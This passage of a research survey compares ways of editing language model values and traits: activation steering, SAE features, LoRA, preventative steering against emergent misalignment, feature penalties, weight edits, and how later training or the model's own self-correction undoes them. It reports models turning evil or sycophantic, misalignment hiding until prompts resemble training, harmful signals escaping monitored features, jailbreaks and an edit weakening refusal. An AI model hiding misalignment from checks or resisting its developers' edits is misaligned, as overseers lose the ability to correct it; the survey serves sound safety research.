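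Fine-tuning on the survey gave average gains of 5.1 points in Falcon3 7B, 10.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.5 in Qwen3 8B. Moving about 9 points of probability from one verdict to its opposite could produce even the largest of these gains. Dense vectors had almost no effect, with gains between −0.8 and 1.2. Gains from DPO, which trained on pairs of statements for and against each value, ranged from −3.6 to 1.1.

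Fine-tuning also failed for conformity, since lowering its ratings didn't produce the expected verdicts in any of the three models. When Nie and colleagues rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions instead of restraint, the average effect became positive in all three. Whether a change in survey ratings carries over to verdicts therefore depends on details of wording, even when the edit changes the weights.

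In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used the value profiles of 152 survey respondents to have Llama-3.1-8B write each person advice on dilemmas where values conflict. For each dilemma, their system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the person and emphasized them with a prompt, dense vectors or LoRA adapters trained with DPO. One language model rated the values in each answer, and another scored the answer's logic from 1 to 5. They measured how well an answer matched the person by the rank correlation between the person's values and those in the answer.

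| Method | Match with the person's values | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| LoRA | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Dense vectors | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Prompt and LoRA | 0.52 | 3.41 |
| Prompt and dense vectors | 0.48 | 3.16 |

The three single methods had similar effects, so their losses in quality are easier to compare than in the Auto Steer experiment. Logical quality fell by 0.54 points with dense vectors, 0.30 with LoRA and 0.18 with prompts. The prompt had an advantage because it also named values to play down. The combined methods worked best, so a developer may not have to choose between them.

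Human readers noticed much less of a change. On a six-point scale, they rated the presence of the two emphasized values only 0.19 points higher in prompted answers than in ordinary ones. They were also less critical of the logic in answers produced with both a prompt and LoRA than the automated judge was. They didn't rate any answers steered with dense vectors, so the evidence for the drawbacks of those vectors comes only from the automated judge.

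In both studies, dense vectors did about as well as DPO trained on similar pairs of texts. Both methods failed when Nie and colleagues built the pairs from short survey statements and tested verdicts on Reddit posts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built theirs from answers to dilemmas and tested advice on new dilemmas from the same collection, and there both methods worked. The similarity between training and test material may matter more than whether the edit changes activations or weights.

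These two studies bear most directly on value change because they measure what a model decides or recommends. Xu and Sun's test, in which prompts separated ethical theories far better than vectors did, is also relevant because it graded reasons. AxBench, the reply to it and the Auto Steer study measure whether a model brings up a topic or responds in a certain manner, and CounterMoral measures which word a model uses for an action.

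### The missing experiment

No study seems to have compared steering SAE features with fine-tuning on the same moral target. Llama-3.1-8B would be a natural model for this comparison, because Yu and colleagues have already steered its moral features, using public SAEs at every fourth layer, and both value studies fine-tuned it. Qwen3-8B could be a second, since it also has public SAEs.

The target might be to give care more weight when it conflicts with authority. The experimenters would write one set of paired answers to such dilemmas and use it to choose SAE features, compute a dense vector and train a LoRA add-on. A prompt would state the same aim. The controls would be random directions of equal length and, following Nie and colleagues, a LoRA add-on trained on the same dilemmas without the change in values. Picking the best of a thousand features would give the SAE edit an advantage,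 so every method should get a similar amount of tuning.

The most important step is to match the size of the effect. Let E(m, s) be the average change in the target score when method m runs at strength s. On a separate set of dilemmas, the experimenters would find the strength for each method at which

E(m, s) = δ

with the same δ for all. For features and dense vectors, s is the usual steering strength. LoRA has a similar dial, because its add-on is a matrix BA that the software adds to the original weights W, and the experimenters can scale it:

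W′ = W + s · BA

A prompt is harder to adjust in small steps, so it makes sense to set δ to the prompt's effect and tune the other methods to match.

Without this step, the comparison can favor the wrong method. Suppose a feature edit raises the care score by 0.6 and lowers accuracy by 6 points, while LoRA raises the score by 0.3 and lowers accuracy by 2 points. LoRA seems to lose less accuracy for each unit of change in the score. But if the feature edit's effect grows in proportion to its strength and its accuracy loss grows with the square of its strength, halving the strength would raise the score by 0.3 and lower accuracy by only 1.5 points, which is better than LoRA. Repeating the test at two or three values of δ would show whether the ranking changes with the size of the edit. A method that can't reach a given δ before the model's text becomes incoherent should count as failing at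 that δ.

With the strengths fixed, the experimenters would run the paraphrase test described earlier on new dilemmas and score the written advice separately for care, authority and fairness. Methods with the same average effect could still differ in how often they shift the advice in the wrong direction and how much the fairness score changes along with the care score. They could also differ in how much they reduce the model's capabilities and in resistance to jailbreaks. The fine-tuned model needs the same checks as the steered ones, since training on narrow data can change behavior broadly.

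## Edits made during training or written into the weights

A feature edit stops working when someone removes the software that applies it. Researchers have tried to avoid this in three ways: using a vector or feature to control what a model learns during fine-tuning, writing a vector into the weights, and adding or subtracting whole sets of weight changes. They targeted traits such as malice, sycophancy and brevity, but did not write a feature for care or fairness into a model in any of the experiments below.

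### Adding the bad trait during training

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are dense vectors for character traits. To build one for evil, the experimenter has a model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and the other telling it to be helpful. The experimenter then discards the answers where the prompt didn't work and contrasts the rest. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process can start from just a written description of the trait.

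One use of the vector is to subtract it at run time from a model that has already turned malicious. Another, called preventative steering, adds the evil vector e during fine-tuning and drops it afterwards:

h′ = h + αe

Adding the evil vector e during fine-tuning can keep the model from becoming more evil. Suppose a set of bad examples is easiest to predict when the activations lie 3 units along e, and the original model sits at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning will change the weights until they supply those 3 units. If the experimenter supplies them instead, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the model returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If the experimenter supplies 5 units, the weights must supply −2 to fit the data, so the finished model sits at −2, further from evil than the original.

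Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this defense on Qwen2.5-7B with four sets of harmful answers. They compared it with several others, including one that mixes in 5% safe examples selected because misaligned models predict them poorly. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the training subject.

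| Training subject | General: ordinary training | General: preventative steering | General: safe examples | Subject: ordinary training | Subject: preventative steering | Subject: safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

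Preventative steering cut broad misalignment by 96.6% on average and made the answers more coherent. In three of the four subjects, though, it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behavior in the training data. That is desirable when the behavior is giving bad legal advice, but it means the vector blocked more than the broad trait. The safe examples cut broad misalignment by 94.3% without any edit to activations, and the model still learned the narrow behavior.

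The main tests of whether preventative steering impairs learning used new tasks instead of a general benchmark. Steering didn't hurt supervised learning of arithmetic with swapped operators, and it raised scores on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. But it severely impaired reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added at strength 1, accuracy was 66.0% after training, and at strength 5 it fell to 38.3%. With a system prompt to be evil and malicious instead of the vector, accuracy reached 91.0%, so the damage seems to come from disturbing the activations, not from the evil role.

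There is little evidence on how this compares with steering after training. Kaczér and colleagues compare their reduction of about 95% with one of about 85% from turning down SAE features in an already misaligned GPT-4o, but the models and questions differ. Applying persona vectors at run time does seem to have little effect on general knowledge. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026), subtracting a persona vector lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by at most about one point, but it also left much of the trait in place.

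### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It denies the model the use of certain directions while it trains. The experimenter compares activations before and after a trial fine-tuning run, and breaks the difference into SAE features or principal components (the directions along which it varies most). A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each direction most and picks those that represent the unwanted concept. If the columns of Q are the chosen directions, at right angles and of length 1, the edit is

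h′ = h − QQᵀh

The edit stays on while the training algorithm works out how to change the weights. If L is the training loss, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = (I − QQᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

so the part of the gradient along the removed directions is zero. Moving the activations along those directions can't improve the model's predictions, and training has no reason to do it. After training, the experimenter takes the edit away.

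Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering across nine set-ups and five model families in *Inoculation Adapters*. Each training set taught one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and the broad misalignment that comes from dangerous sports advice. A method that simply prevents learning fails this test because it also blocks the wanted trait. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering.

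However, this result provides little evidence about SAE features. Riché and colleagues used only principal components, and computed them from a model trained on separate data showing the unwanted trait, whereas the original method uses a model trained on the task itself. Their own method did better than both. They train one LoRA adapter to have the unwanted trait, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

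### Penalizing SAE features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, worked with SAE features throughout. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and looked for features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the original model with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction:

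L = L_task + λ · average of [Σ max(0, fᵢ − fᵢ,original)² + Σ max(0, fⱼ,original − fⱼ)²]

The first sum covers the features that had risen, and the second covers the features that had fallen. If a harmful feature's original activation on a token is 2, raising it to 5 adds 9 to the first sum, and lowering it to 1 adds nothing. The model can therefore still change in every other way.

With λ at 1,000, misalignment on new questions fell from 40% to 21%. At 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on other kinds of harmful data, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. At an intermediate strength, averaged over six subjects, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalizing random features didn't help. This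 is good evidence that the 20 features matter. The trade-off was also better than with preventative steering or with run-time steering after training.

Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalized layer didn't stop this, but restoring the penalized layer's original activations as the model wrote its answers did. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, in a form the 20 features didn't capture. A new search found other features at the same layer that could steer the misaligned model, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Low activity in a set of "harm" features doesn't prove that a model is harmless, particularly after training that pushed it toward using others.

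Kaczér, Riché, and Ustaomeroglu and their colleagues each found that their own method had the best trade-off, which is a reason to wait for a comparison by researchers who haven't proposed one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) didn't test preventative steering, but it shows that common training fixes can leave bad behavior hidden until a prompt resembles the training context. This is a reason to test more than the standard questions.

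### Writing a vector into the weights

Some run-time edits have an exact equivalent in the weights. A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying its internal activations z by a matrix W. Removing the direction d from the result gives

Wz − ddᵀWz = (W − ddᵀW)z

so a developer can store W − ddᵀW in place of W and discard the run-time software. If d points along the first coordinate, this just sets the first row of W to zero. The developer must do the same to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Adding ddᵀW instead of subtracting it amplifies the direction, but only where the model already uses it. A constant addition, the most common edit in the moral experiments, can't go into W at all, because it doesn't depend on z. It would need a separate bias term.

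Other methods approximate the effect of a steering vector v with a small change to each matrix:

ΔW = λvkᵀ

Here k determines which inputs trigger the change, and λ determines how strong it is. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply this change to individual attention heads and neurons. They choose k so that the change is largest on inputs where the component already writes along v. They strengthen components whose average output points towards v, weaken those whose output points away from it, and leave the rest unchanged. At matched performance on other tasks, their method beat the best run-time steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. It also lists the heads and neurons it changed. Perin and colleagues instead choose k so that the change moves the output towards v on the model's average input.

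### Adding and subtracting weights

The third approach needs fine-tuning but treats the result like a vector. In contrastive weight steering, which *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) credits to Fierro and Roger, the experimenter fine-tunes two copies of a model towards opposite behaviors. With θ for the original weights and θ₊ and θ₋ for the two copies, the edited weights are

θ′ = θ + k[(θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ)] = θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

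As with a dense vector, the subtraction should cancel what the two sides share, which here is the format and subject of the training data. A simpler version, the task vector, uses the weight change from a single fine-tuning run.

Perin and colleagues compared these methods with run-time persona vectors. The table shows their attempts to suppress three traits in Llama-3.1-8B. Trait scores run from 0 to 100, and the last two columns give the lowest accuracy across the three edits.

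| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Lowest MMLU | Lowest GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Run-time persona vector | 58.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 62.2 | 72.8 |
| Perin and colleagues' weight edit | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.6 | 68.3 | 76.7 |
| Task vector | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 67.0 | 75.6 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 1.6 | 3.3 | 24.9 | 64.2 | 0.3 |

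The unedited model's high trait scores here presumably reflect prompts that asked for the traits, since it scored 0 for evil in another part of the study. All four weight edits counteracted these prompts far better than run-time steering did. Contrastive weight steering removed most of each trait, but its edit against hallucination left the model unable to solve math problems. Its other two edits left math accuracy above 77%, so averaging the three results would have hidden this failure.

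The advantage of weight edits for adding a trait depended on the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive weight steering scored 65.6 for evil and run-time steering only 8.6, but for sycophancy the two methods scored about the same, at 91.0 and 90.5. The ease of adding evil is also a risk with open models, because anyone who can subtract such a change from a model's weights can add it instead.

These scores measure how strongly a trait appears, but give little evidence of whether it carries over to new wording or unfamiliar situations. Weight changes reportedly combine well. *First-Order Steering* (2026) describes combining several steering vectors as an unsolved problem, whereas earlier work had combined fine-tuned weight changes with high accuracy. Being able to combine changes would matter to a developer who wanted to adjust both care and honesty.

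Weight edits and activation edits can't always reproduce each other's effects. A transformer block takes in x and outputs x + F(x). As *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out, fine-tuning the block changes only F(x), while an activation edit after the block acts on the sum. Training both kinds of edit together gave better results than training either alone.

### Models that correct themselves under steering

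A run-time edit can fail while still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while turning up an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly sensible answer, with the feature still turned up.

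Researchers set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Adding an instruction to notice and correct any drift off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's improvement rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

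Reading its own off-topic text can prompt the model to correct itself, even if it doesn't detect the edit. When McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and its restarts nearly always succeeded.

What happens after the restart is harder to explain. With steering left on, the model's continuation had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction therefore helps by more than returning the conversation to the right subject. The cause could be its wording or an internal process. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction cut the success rate by about a quarter, whereas switching off random features didn't reduce it.

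McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could work against beneficial steering, but they didn't test steering related to values. A model may be less likely to notice a moral edit, because an answer that gives loyalty a little more weight than usual is still reasonable, whereas an answer about probability that discusses lying down is plainly wrong. However, the researchers counted only restarts that the model put into words, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to its usual view without saying so. The higher rate in the one large model could be due to its size, design or training.

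### Later training can undo a lasting edit

An edit written into the weights doesn't have to be reapplied, but most open models are trained further after release, which could undo it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote a direction for brevity into five models and then trained all the weights further, either on supervised examples from a general instruction dataset or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model scores the answers. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to requests for a brief summary.

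| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised training | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 75 |

RLHF preserved the change in all five models. Supervised training preserved it in the three Llama models but removed it completely in SOLAR and mostly in Qwen. A second edit, which weakened refusal, faded much more under supervised training, where about one in a thousand training examples was a refusal.

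Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades when the training data work against it. That fits the difference between the two edits, but not the result for SOLAR, because the data contained little that directly discouraged short answers. The researchers also didn't vary the amount of opposing data, and the supervised and RLHF runs used different datasets.

More surprisingly, further training reversed at most 0.79% of an edit to the weights, even in models whose behavior had returned to normal. Training had restored the old behavior in another way, much as it did under the penalty in *BLOCK-EM*. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit still works just because it is still in the weights.

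Values that a model learned by ordinary fine-tuning have the same weakness. LoRA edits carried over best to paraphrases in CounterMoral, but that doesn't make their effects permanent. About 120 examples were enough to realign OpenAI's misaligned model, and training can also remove good behavior. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were trained on another 60,000 examples about chemistry. Their scores for values and safety fell, and the success rate of simple harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Learned values can therefore fade even when the new data doesn't oppose them. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

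How well a model's values survive later training seems to depend on when it learned them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behavior learned in fine-tuning but not behavior learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that good behavior learned from pretraining data survived later training on harmless tasks. The chemistry experiment supports this for values, since the models with value training from the start of pretraining kept the highest scores, though this early training gave them no clear protection against harmful requests. In the stages after pretraining, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that training on preferences then changes them little.

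Some later training may also make values more durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning to have beneficial traits with the same model before that training. After both were fine-tuned on harmful data, the earlier version's score on a misalignment test fell by 0.36 and the trained version's fell by 0.08. The comparison can't show how much of this difference came from training for beneficial traits, because reinforcement learning of any kind might have had some of the same effect.

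A model's values do not all fade to the same degree. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that how much compassion survived post-training depended on the domain. It also cites evidence that ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that training on code does less harm than training on general chat, apparently because code has little in common with the safety data.

### Five practical differences

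| | Run-time edit | Direction added, removed or penalized in training | Vector written into the weights | Fine-tuning or weight arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must reapply | The edit, on every run | Nothing at run time, but the protection in each new training run | Nothing | Nothing, if the changed weights stay loaded |
| What can undo it | Removing the software, hostile prompts, sometimes the model's own correction | Longer or later training | Later training | Later training, even on unrelated data |
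| Cost | Building the vector or SAE, plus a little computation per token | The same, plus fine-tuning | Building the vector | Training data and one or two fine-tuning runs |
| What one can inspect | The direction and its strength | The chosen directions, but not what the model learned instead | The exact change to each matrix | The weight change, with no labels |
| How to reverse it | Turn it off | Go back to the weights from before training | Subtract the stored change | Unload the add-on or subtract the change |

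Who controls the model matters most for the second row. A user who can only send prompts can't remove any of these edits, though a jailbreak may get past them. A run-time edit isn't part of the downloaded weights, so someone who downloads them has nothing to remove. Removing an edit written into the weights takes some training, but the chemistry examples suggest that training may also remove it by accident.

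The compute an edit requires also depends on whether the tools for it already exist. Kaczér and colleagues computed a persona vector in less than one GPU-hour. Training an SAE takes far more, so for most developers an SAE edit is practical only on a model that already has a public SAE.

The reversals in the last row don't always restore the original model. Completely removing a direction destroys information, since many different matrices W give the same W − ddᵀW, so a developer can't undo the edit without a copy of the original weights. If the model has been trained further since the edit, subtracting the edit won't exactly restore the old behavior, because the rest of the network has adapted to it.

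Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering wherever a developer can use it, because the developer can recompute the vector after each round of training. An edit in the weights stays fixed while the rest of the model changes, so the developer has to retest the behavior after each round.
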